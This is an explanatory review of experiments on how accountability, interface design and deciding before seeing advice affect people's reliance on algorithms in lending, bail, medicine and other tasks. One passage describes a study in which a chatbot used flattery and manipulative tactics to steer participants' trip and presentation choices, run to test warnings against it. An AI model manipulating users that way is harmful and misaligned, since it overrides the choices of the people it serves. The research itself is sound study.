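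The officer knows about the review before he opens the baker's file, so the timing is right. But he also knows what the manager thinks of the algorithm. If he accepts its recommendation to refuse the loan, he can expect few questions. If he wants to grant the loan, he will need to find out why the score is low, perhaps ring the baker, and prepare for an argument and possibly for the blame if she defaults. The review therefore encourages him to agree with the recommendation whether or not it is right.

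The officer clicks "refuse" and then has to enter his reasons on the form. By now he has committed himself, so he looks for facts that support refusal. He writes that the applicant has an eighteen-month gap in her employment and that bakeries often fail, both of which are true. His manager reads this and is satisfied that he engaged with the file, although he never asked about the reason for the gap. Managers who review the process can miss this unless they check what the officer opened and which questions he left unanswered.

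The bank could ask for the officer's reasons before he sees the score. That would remove the recommendation he is tempted to defend, although he might still guess it. The bank could also give the review to someone with no known opinion of the algorithm, who examines agreements as closely as overrides. However, an employer's preferences are hard to hide for long. Wilkins (2019) observes in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that in many real situations people know their audience, such as a manager or voters.

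Answering to an audience whose views are known isn't always harmful. If the officer's manager were known for asking about women refused after maternity leave, he would probably look into employment gaps in order to conform. He might do it only to please her, which may not count as moral attention. But he would at least find out why the baker had been away from work, and after a few such files he might start to care about the reasons.

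### Experiments with newer aids and AI advice

Later experiments give some support to the student result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students identified friends and enemies in a simulated combat task. Students made more errors with an aid that was 60% reliable than with one that was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. Accountability may have led them to check the poorer aid more carefully.

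Wilkins tested whether accountability works when no authority figure is in the room. Forty people played a simulation game with an automated partner. He told half of them to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in their own and their partner's scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions or how demanding they found the task. This is a weak test of accountability specifically, because people who think nobody is recording their game may not bother to play well.

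In a simulated hiring task, participants chose applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. They checked the data more thoroughly if their instructions warned of possible system errors, but not if the instructions stressed their own responsibility for the decision. This resembles Skitka's finding that training about typical errors worked better than an order to verify. A reminder of responsibility is weaker than an expected interview, though, because no one will question the participants about their decisions.

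Other recent experiments vary pressures similar to a duty to justify decisions. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used financial incentives and time limits to put pressure on people judging whether online reviews were spam. The effects depended on the type of explanation the system gave, and pressure sometimes increased overreliance. Raising the stakes for the loan officer could therefore make him rely too much on the score. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) report four studies, modelled on research into social conformity, in which people gave up their own judgement for an algorithm's. They propose that people do so partly because workplaces and other social structures give algorithms legitimacy, which creates pressure to go along with them. If so, the officer could feel pressure to agree with the algorithm even if his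 manager had never mentioned it.

Accountability could also make people rely on an algorithm more or less, depending on how they think it looks to others. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, compare advice from humans and algorithms in settings with more and less accountability. They reason that managers may rely on an algorithm because they expect their audience to value its objectivity. But accountable people also analyse advice more critically, so an algorithm's known error rate may put them off. The loan officer could tell his manager that he followed the model because it is objective, or that he overrode it because it is wrong one time in five.

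A more direct test, the preregistered experiment *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, began in October 2025 and is due to run until December 2027. Participants forecast product demand from two numbers, with or without an AI tool. The researchers vary accountability for the tool's errors separately from trust in the tool, which should help distinguish people who follow advice because they believe it from people who follow it because they expect to have to answer for the result.

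## The claim that reasoning first cuts displaced responsibility by 47 per cent

Asking the loan officer for his reasons before he sees the score might also make him feel that the decision is his own. *It's Not My Responsibility* (Westover, 2025), a preprint on professionals who work with algorithms, makes the most direct claim of this kind. It reports that responsibility displacement was 47% lower in organisations that required professionals to give their reasoning before seeing the algorithm's recommendation than in those with ordinary approval procedures. However, the paper doesn't show where the figure comes from, and several of its other numbers are inconsistent.

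### How people avoid feeling responsible

Westover builds on the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which tries to explain how people with ordinary moral standards can do harm without feeling bad about it. One mechanism is displacement of responsibility, though Bandura wrote mainly about people who shift it to human authorities. Another is diffusion of responsibility, in which so many people share a decision that none of them feels responsible for it. The officer might think that the developers built the model, the compliance department approved it and he only clicked a button.

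Westover's third mechanism is moral distancing, in which the officer thinks about a risk score instead of a woman with a bakery. It resembles two of the mechanisms he lists from Bandura, dehumanising people and playing down the consequences for them, but is not on that list itself.

Reasoning before seeing the recommendation could plausibly reduce displaced responsibility, because a loan officer who has worked out his own view has less reason to regard the decision as the system's. But it could also increase displacement if he writes a good case for granting the loan, sees the score, refuses the loan and tells himself that the system overruled him.

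### The survey and the vignettes

Westover surveyed 187 professionals who used algorithms at work, 67 in financial services, 73 in healthcare and 47 in criminal justice. People who felt freer to make their own decisions scored higher on moral engagement, a scale that measures whether people consider the ethics of their decisions and feel responsible for the results. Those who found their algorithm more transparent scored lower on displacement of responsibility, with a correlation of −0.56. This does not show that transparency reduces displacement, since people who feel responsible may try harder to learn how the system works.

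He also ran an experiment in which 134 professionals read short fictional cases. The cases varied in how much the algorithm constrained the decision, whether it showed its reasoning and whether the result was good or bad. In one, a restaurant owner wants a loan, but her risk score is above the limit and bank policy requires the reader to decline unless a senior manager approves. She borrows elsewhere and her business grows.

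Participants rated their own responsibility at 3.12 out of 7 when the algorithm constrained them heavily and 4.37 when it did not. The lower rating may not reflect moral disengagement, because someone whose employer forbids a loan really is less responsible for refusing it. Participants rated their responsibility at 4.08 when the algorithm showed its reasoning and 3.41 when it did not. Taken at face value, this suggests that seeing a system's explanation increases felt responsibility, at least for imagined decisions.

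### Where the 47% figure comes from

The vignettes, as Westover describes them, did not test pre-recommendation reasoning. None of the six samples asks the reader to give reasons before seeing the algorithm's output, and no survey question asks whether the respondent's employer requires this. In the text, he attributes the 47% to a comparison of organisations, but he doesn't say how many there were or how else they differed. An employer that asks for reasons first may also give its staff more time or be more lenient when they override the algorithm. In his table of results, he instead calls the figure a reduction "compared to control conditions", which suggests an experiment.

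The same table gives reductions of 42% in financial services, 51% in healthcare and 36% in criminal justice. Their average is 43%, or 44% if each sector is weighted by its share of the survey. A weighted average would be 47% only if healthcare had at least 56% of the weight, but it supplied 39% of the survey's participants. The two groups may have contained different mixes of sectors, but the paper contains no explanation for the discrepancy. For the other five interventions in the table, the overall figure is within one percentage point of the sector average.

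The effect would also be very large. The average displacement score in the survey was 4.41 on a 1 to 7 scale. A 47% cut would lower it to about 2.3, a fall of roughly 1.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary). By comparison, displacement was 24% lower where staff had helped to introduce the algorithm than where managers had imposed it. A writing requirement could conceivably have twice that effect, but Westover does not report the scores behind the 47% figure. It is also unclear which survey questions measured displacement, because the questionnaire in the appendix has no separate scale for it.

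The analysis contains other errors too. Westover attributes 51% of the effect of algorithmic constraints on moral disengagement to displacement, 38% to diffusion and 32% to distancing, which adds up to 121%. He seems to have divided the three estimated effects by 0.47, although they sum to 0.57. Dividing by 0.57 would give 42%, 32% and 26%.

He also reports the same test result, F(1,132) = 12.47, for both the effect of constraint on felt responsibility and the added benefit of combining ethics training with supportive policies. As he describes them, the vignettes did not vary training. Each participant read two scenarios according to the methods section, but six according to the protocol in the appendix. These problems are a good reason not to rely on the 47% figure, which has no visible data behind it, though they don't prove it wrong.

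### What the interviews support

Westover's 42 interviews are more useful. A financial analyst told him, "If it says deny the loan, I deny the loan." A loan officer described relief at not carrying the whole weight of hard decisions. Some interviewees may have been accurately describing their employers' rules. That explanation is less convincing at one regional bank, where an internal audit found that 28% of loan officers had manipulated the data they entered to get the decision they wanted. When Westover interviewed these officers, they still described the algorithm as making the decisions.

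One probation officer's employer required a written assessment before the system's recommendation appeared. The officer said this made them much less likely to defer to the system: "I have to engage my own expertise first." This is one person's account of their own behaviour, but it gives researchers a sensible hypothesis to test.

An experiment could randomly assign loan officers to write reasons before seeing the score, to record only a decision before seeing it, or to see the score from the start. All three groups would then rate their own responsibility and the system's. The decision-only group is needed to separate the effect of writing reasons from the effect of deciding first. Trials that test only the effect of deciding first, including those with physicians, therefore cannot replace this experiment.

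### Felt responsibility in randomised experiments

Randomised experiments show that people feel less responsible when an algorithm leaves them no choice. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, 274 participants dealt with ten emergencies, and an AI system let them choose from six, four, two or one of the possible actions. The researchers made every action in the last emergency end in a crash. Participants with one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with one action did not rate the developer as more responsible. Faas and colleagues conclude the same about the AI system, although its ratings differed significantly in one comparison. This looks more like a loss of felt responsibility than displacement, and it seems a reasonable reaction to having no choice.

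In other experiments, people also report feeling less responsible when an AI takes part. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack at the risk of collateral damage. They reported feeling less responsible when they interacted with either of two AIs. But an indirect measure of their sense of control over their actions rose in the morally difficult situations, so a questionnaire may miss some of the changes.

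*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* randomly assigned people to read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. Their rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 out of 7 with low involvement to 3.87 with high involvement, while their rating of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76. But the scenarios described how much authority the human had, so participants may only have been reporting what they had read.

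*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four vignette experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read that a two-member lending team had made a mistake, in most cases a harmful one such as discriminating against applicants, and that it was unclear which member was at fault. They assigned a person 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was a human colleague. They did so even when they had to imagine being that person. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to the belief that an AI has less freedom to choose its actions.

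This result goes against the idea that people readily push responsibility onto machines, but it is compatible with the other results because nobody in these experiments worked alone. The loan officer could feel more responsible when working with an algorithm than with a colleague, but less responsible than he would alone.

Few experiments vary the explanation itself. In one, people used an app to judge whether mushrooms were edible, then read about someone who was poisoned after the app gave wrong advice. Participants blamed the AI less if the app had explained its outputs. This runs against an argument in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that people may blame an algorithm more if it appears able to give reasons for its decisions. However, the mushroom experiment measured blame for a fictional accident, and people who blame an AI less do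 not necessarily feel more responsible themselves. Researchers who tested price estimates with explanations on 200 people expect that an explanation can help people evaluate advice critically, but can also make the system seem more competent, so that people shift responsibility to it.

### Interfaces that make cheating easier

There is much better evidence that interface design can change moral behaviour. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people watch ten die rolls on a screen and paid them one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six earned six cents whatever the actual roll. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them, instructing it in one of three ways.

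| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate, and the half who delegated behaved much as people had in the first. Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating easier because people could ask for more money without saying how the machine should get it. They used a strict measure that counted any setting short of full accuracy as dishonest, but a measure based on the size of the false reports gave the same main results.

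These experiments tested delegation. Participants gave instructions to a machine, whereas the loan officer receives a recommendation and decides what to do with it. Nobody received a system explanation or had to state reasons before seeing a recommendation. Participants also answered questions about moral emotions, but their answers showed no clear pattern, so the results do not establish that people cheated because they felt less responsible.

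*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* comes closer to that question. Participants shared money with another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave less, and people who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. More generous types were also more likely to use the AI, so the lower giving probably wasn't due to selfish people choosing it more often. This fits the idea that the AI eased people's consciences, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to use it.

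In an interview for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat*, the researchers who ran the die-roll experiments recommend interfaces that make it easier to reflect on the consequences of an instruction. Showing people those consequences may not be enough. In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues gave 788 people the same kind of dial and let half of them preview what the machine would report at each setting. Those with the preview explored more settings and predicted their earnings more accurately, but they cheated just as much. The average setting was 4.28 with the preview and 4.09 without it, where 7 meant full cheating.

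The researchers also relabelled the dial "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" for half of the participants. This lowered the average setting from 4.80 to 3.56, and the most common choice changed from full cheating to full honesty. Bandura called the use of harmless-sounding words for harmful acts euphemistic labelling and counted it as a mechanism of moral disengagement. People who saw the blunt labels did not report more guilt, but they considered a high setting less morally acceptable, which suggests that the words drew their attention to the moral issue.

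The preview showed what the machine would do but not why, so it was not quite a system explanation. Still, the result suggests that the loan officer could understand how many points the baker lost for an eighteen-month employment gap without seeing anything wrong. A note that the gap was maternity leave might do more to make him notice a problem, although, unlike the participants, he does not earn extra money by ignoring such information.

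## The 2021 experiment on making people think before accepting AI advice

Interfaces can also make people pause before they accept an algorithm's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that do this. The designs reduced overreliance, but people's decisions were no more accurate overall. Participants never had to give reasons, so the experiment is evidence about the effects of deciding before seeing the advice and similar forms of cognitive forcing, not about the effects of giving reasons before seeing a recommendation. Later papers sometimes miss this difference. For example, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the experiment as requiring people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of the three designs required this.

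### Changing one ingredient in a meal

Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with something low in carbohydrates that tasted similar. For a plate of chicken, rice and broccoli, for instance, they would have to replace the rice. They chose the ingredient from one list of about ten and its replacement from another list of about ten, so random guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

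The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which was low in carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with figures for how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. A participant who read the list carefully could catch the mistake by noticing that the rice was missing. The loan officer's list of factors is less helpful because it shows him the employment gap but not the maternity leave that caused it.

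Some participants saw only the photograph, with no AI advice. Two plain designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. The three forcing designs used the same explanation but did not show it immediately. In one, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen read "AI is processing the image".

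Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They analysed data from 199 of them, after excluding 49 who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate and 12 who had used only designs that the paper does not cover. Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions and used a different design in each. The first question in each block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on six of the other 24.

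### Fewer errors followed, but no gain in accuracy

| | No AI | Plain explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Removed the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the right ingredient and chose the best replacement | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **All questions** | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
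| Removed the right ingredient and chose the best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| **Ratings from 1 to 5** | | | |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs lowered overreliance from 64% to 48% for the choice of which ingredient to remove. Overreliance on the AI's complete suggestion, including the replacement, fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. People with no AI did much better on these questions than either group, so forcing undid only part of the harm from the wrong advice.

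Over all questions, people did about equally well with the forcing designs and the plain designs because two opposite changes roughly cancelled out, as in the example of the bank's 100 test cases. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with a plain design and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. Forcing therefore seems to have made people better at rejecting bad advice but slightly worse at using good advice.

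The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Only about 45 people used each design, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. But a bank that wants its officer to decide first cannot cite this experiment as evidence that deciding first works better than a 30-second delay.

### Designs that worked better and pleased less

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to dislike the designs that made them think harder, and concluded that there is a trade-off between how well a design reduces overreliance and how much people like it. People found these designs significantly more complex than the plain ones. They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, but those differences were not significant.

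The evidence for a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it is mainly correlational. When the AI was wrong, people did worse if they trusted and liked their system more, and were better at spotting the right ingredient if they found the task difficult. This fits the idea that effective designs are unpleasant, but people who trust the AI are also more likely to follow its mistakes whichever design they use. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) reports Buçinca as saying that participants disliked the interventions. This slightly overstates their dislike, since they still preferred a forcing design to working without the AI.

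Even a mild dislike could matter in an office, where people use the same system all day and may look for ways around it. The loan officer could learn to click "refuse" on every file just to reveal the score. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only when this is likely to improve the decision. This would require predicting those cases, and the most obvious signal, the AI's own uncertainty, would miss the mistakes it makes confidently.

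### People who enjoy thinking

Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants into two groups at the median score. They were concerned that forcing people to think might mostly help those who already did well.

| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition: plain | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: plain | Low: forcing |
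|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the ingredient the AI suggested | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

People high in need for cognition improved significantly on all three measures. The others improved significantly only at removing the right ingredient, probably because a forcing design gives people an opportunity to think but no motivation to use it. Someone who dislikes mental effort can wait out the 30 seconds without thinking, or enter a quick guess to see the AI's answer. People low in need for cognition also did worse on the task overall, choosing the best swap 23% of the time, compared with 44% for those high in it, so they may have had less knowledge to draw on.

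But the gap is smaller than it first appears. Both halves improved by a similar amount at removing the right ingredient, and a result that is significant in one half but not the other does not establish that the halves differ. People who enjoy thinking less followed the AI's mistakes less often partly because they made more mistakes of their own, so their low overreliance is not reassuring.

People high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking more, trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the plain ones. The others rated them about the same. Buçinca and colleagues infer that the others might accept stricter designs, and might need them. For the bank, this would mean using the strictest designs with officers who skim their files, if it could identify them.

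### The earlier loan and bail experiments

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) had already compared having people decide before they saw the algorithm's advice with showing them explanations of that advice. In one task, 1,156 people estimated how likely defendants were to be arrested again or miss their court date if released before trial. In the other, 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default. Everyone judged 40 real cases from short profiles, and Green and Chen knew how each had turned out.

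They scored each prediction with a Brier score:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)².

The outcome is 0 if the borrower repays and 1 if she defaults. For a borrower who repays, a predicted risk of 0% scores 1, 50% scores 0.75 and 100% scores 0.

One group worked without the algorithm, and another saw its prediction from the start. A third group made their own decision before seeing the prediction, and a fourth saw the prediction with a list of the features that raised or lowered it most. The remaining groups either started with the prediction filled in as their answer or learned the true outcome after every case.

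| Average score | Bail task | Loan task |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Prediction shown from the start | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Deciding first | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Prediction shown, then the true outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Deciding first produced the best human scores in both tasks. Explanations were not significantly better than the bare prediction. The advantage of deciding first looks tiny in these units, so Green and Chen also calculated how much of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm each design closed:

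gain = (design's score − unaided score) ÷ (algorithm's score − unaided score).

Having people decide before they saw the algorithm's prediction closed 60% of the gap in the bail task and 82% in the loan task. Showing them the prediction from the start closed 46% in the bail task and 68% in the loan task. Every group still did worse than the algorithm alone.

When participants decided first, most of the improvement appeared before they saw the advice on the case. Their first answers averaged 0.772 in the bail task and 0.799 in the loan task, well above the scores of people who never saw the algorithm. Green and Chen think participants learned to guess better by comparing their guesses with the algorithm's predictions. An experienced loan officer may have less to learn this way than a member of the public.

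The one possible advantage of explanations appeared in the loan task, where people who saw them relied more on the algorithm when its predictions were better. No other group did this in either task. But in the bail task, people who saw explanations relied on the algorithm less when its predictions were better, so the loan result is weak support for giving the officer a list of factors.

Green and Chen could study fairness only in the bail task, because the loan data did not record race. When the algorithm predicted a higher risk than unaided people did, participants who saw its prediction from the start moved 50% of the way towards it for black defendants but 12% for white defendants. Among those who decided before seeing the prediction, the difference was 7 percentage points instead of 38.

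Part of that fall may come from how Green and Chen measured it. For people who decided first, they measured movement from each person's first answer, so any racial bias already in that answer would not count. They also compared final predictions with the algorithm's, which avoids this problem. Relative to the algorithm, people rated black defendants as riskier than white ones by 2.3 percentage points when they saw the prediction from the start, and by 0.6 points when they decided first. This is reasonable evidence that deciding first made the outcomes more equal, although some bias may have remained.

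The more equal treatment of defendants is not evidence that participants thought about fairness. Neither Green and Chen nor Buçinca and colleagues asked participants for moral reasons. In an exit survey about how they made their predictions, 4.4% of participants in the bail task mentioned considering race and 2.2% mentioned ignoring it. The rest may have treated defendants more equally simply because they read the profiles before seeing a number.

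### Avoiding an anchor and defending an answer

Deciding first might help because people form a view before the advice can influence them. Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first figure one sees and adjust too little. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, recounts how Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people to estimate what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had seen 10 answered 25% on average, and those who had seen 65 answered 45%. A poor credit score could anchor the loan officer in the same way.

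Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people in Spain who judged defendants from witness statements. In one of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. But in the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of those who saw its assessment first judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged before seeing it. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found that people's judgements shifted towards the AI's wrong assessments.

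Another possible mechanism is commitment, which resembles defensive bolstering. Once the officer has recorded an answer, he may defend it. This protects him from bad advice if his first answer was good. But suppose he clicks "refuse" on a florist's application on a hunch that florists fail, and the algorithm correctly recommends granting the loan. If he sticks to his answer, deciding first has caused underreliance. Overconfidence would make this worse. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI.

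The evidence for commitment is mixed. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, participants who judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their own verdict. Only 43% gave the right verdict after seeing it, not significantly more than the 34% among people who saw the assessment first. Ten of the 74 adopted the AI's verdict and another 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt, so recording an answer did not stop people from abandoning it. But in an earlier experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and seldom changed their minds. They may have been defending their answers, but they also knew that the computer was wrong about a third of the time.

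Buçinca's results suggest that people do not need to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Those who waited 30 seconds or clicked to see the advice had no recorded answer to defend, yet their results did not differ significantly from those of people who decided first.

Collins objects to calling any of this a bias. In one experiment he examines, the researchers told participants that an AI was 85% accurate, let them see it perform that well in training, and then made it much worse. Following the AI's advice was sensible given what the participants knew. He also notes that whatever made people follow fewer wrong recommendations in that experiment made them follow fewer right ones too. He thinks the usual problem is that people adjust good advice too much. This is a strong objection if the aim is average accuracy, but a bank might still accept slightly lower accuracy if its officers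 caught more unfair refusals.

### Tests and reviews since 2025

Newer experiments outside medicine do not consistently find a benefit from making people think before accepting AI advice. Separate trials have tested having physicians decide before they see the advice. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two studies, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Giving participants only part of the AI's explanation, so that they had to work out the rest, reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions.

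*AI Watchdog* (2026) found no such benefit from making people write. In its preregistered experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other manipulative tactics to steer their choices. Without a warning, people went along with the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. Warnings during the conversation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they did not comply detectably less than people who got no warning. The researchers suggest that writing may have used up attention people needed to examine the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing failed to counteract biased AI advice.

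Meta-analyses, which combine results from many experiments, address the wider question of what people add to an algorithm. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which updates itself as new studies appear, finds that people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments reached the same conclusion. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task than the AI, and did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

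These averages do not isolate the effect of deciding first, but they suggest that it is most likely to be worthwhile when the person can find relevant information that the algorithm did not take into account. The loan officer, for example, may find out about the maternity leave if he opens the baker's file before he answers. If he has only the same figures as a more accurate algorithm, his independent answer will often be worse than its score.

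## Physicians who judge before seeing the AI's answer

Two trials published in 2026 tested whether physicians do better when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. Judging first might help physicians more than most volunteers in experiments, because their training makes their first answers more useful. In one trial, the AI gradually failed, and physicians who judged first were no better at overruling it than those who didn't. In the other, the AI was good, and physicians did about equally well whether they or the AI went first. The second trial also found that an AI shown a physician's opinion tends to repeat it.

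### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 people classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents working under supervision, and only 11 were experienced doctors. Everyone learned that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing.

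Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before hearing each sound. The other half listened first, gave their own verdict and rated their confidence in it, but did not have to explain what they had heard or why it seemed abnormal. Then they saw the AI's verdict and could listen again and change their answer.

The researchers scripted the AI's verdicts so that they got worse with each block of ten sounds.

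| Block | AI's correct verdicts | Normal sounds called abnormal | Abnormal sounds called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 | 5 |

Each recording came with a picture of its sound. In the last block, the researchers paired each recording with the picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

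Participants' accuracy after seeing the AI's verdict fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who had judged first scored 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and those who had seen the AI's verdict first scored 65%. Because the AI was wrong about every sound and there were only two possible answers, every wrong answer agreed with the AI. Overreliance was therefore 48% in the group that judged first and 35% in the other.

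In the group that judged first, participants' initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so mishearing the sounds was not the problem. From the second block onwards, these answers were also more accurate than the ones people gave with the AI's help. Some participants must have classified a sound correctly, seen the AI disagree and switched to the wrong answer. Agudo and colleagues saw something similar with criminal cases, where many people abandoned a correct verdict after seeing the AI's.

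### Doubting oneself before doubting the AI

Giving way to the AI can be reasonable at first. Let *h* be the physician's accuracy and *q* the AI's. If their mistakes are independent and there are two possible answers, the probability that the AI is right when they disagree is

*q*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *q*)].

A physician who is right 80% of the time and believes the 96% figure gets 0.192 ÷ 0.224, or 86%. She should usually defer.

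However, under the same assumptions, she would be expected to disagree with the AI on only about two of every ten sounds. With the AI's scripted errors, she would disagree with it about three times in the first block, four in the second, five in the third and eight in the last. By the last block, a broken AI explains the disagreements much better than a sudden loss of her own ability.

After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants, three in each group, reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline. This included eight of those who judged first and ten in the other group, even though judging first should have made the decline easier to notice, because those participants had committed to an answer before each disagreement.

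Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that judged first, confidence in the initial answers had fallen significantly by the third block, even though those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. The researchers think the advertised 96% may have led people to question their own judgement instead of the system's.

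This is plausible, but the difference in timing is weak evidence for it. Participants rated their confidence on every sound but their trust only on every fifth, and trust ratings varied much more from person to person. A fall in confidence would therefore be easier to detect than an equal fall in trust. Across both groups, confidence after seeing the AI's verdict fell by 0.35 points on a five-point scale from the first block to the last, and trust fell by 0.37. The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

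The loan officer could make the same mistake. Suppose the bank tells him that its model has passed every test, and then an update makes it penalise employment gaps more heavily. Each time he disagrees with a score, he may conclude that he has misjudged the applicant. The bank could notice the change before he does if it logs its officers' answers before they see the score and counts how often the two disagree. Schlicker and colleagues recommend something similar for medicine, arguing that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability because they can monitor a system across many patients, while a busy physician sees one at a time. The record of first answers might then be useful even if deciding first does not help the person deciding.

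### Limits of the heart-sound experiment

The experiment is better evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm. The 13-point gap in the last block amounts to little more than one heart sound in ten per person. With 24 people per group, the spread of the scores implies a standard error of about 7 points for that gap, so it would not be statistically significant on its own. The researchers found a significant difference in how the two groups' accuracy changed across the four blocks, but the groups did about equally well over all 40 sounds.

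The blocks always came in the same order, so participants may have been tired by the time the AI was at its worst. Tiredness alone would probably have made their first answers less accurate too, but those answers did not get worse. The mismatched pictures are a harder problem because they appeared only in the last block, along with the AI's complete failure, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the result there.

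The task also gave physicians little information. They could not examine the patient, ask about symptoms or check other readings. On average, they rated their own skill at listening to hearts as 3 out of 5. Physicians might defend a first answer better if they had more information, or if they had to write down their reasons, because a note such as "clear murmur between the first and second beats" is harder to abandon than a click on "abnormal". The experiment did not test either possibility.

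### Diagnoses with written reasons

In the other trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), physicians did have to give reasons. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Two graders who did not know the physicians' groups scored the answers on a 19-point scale.

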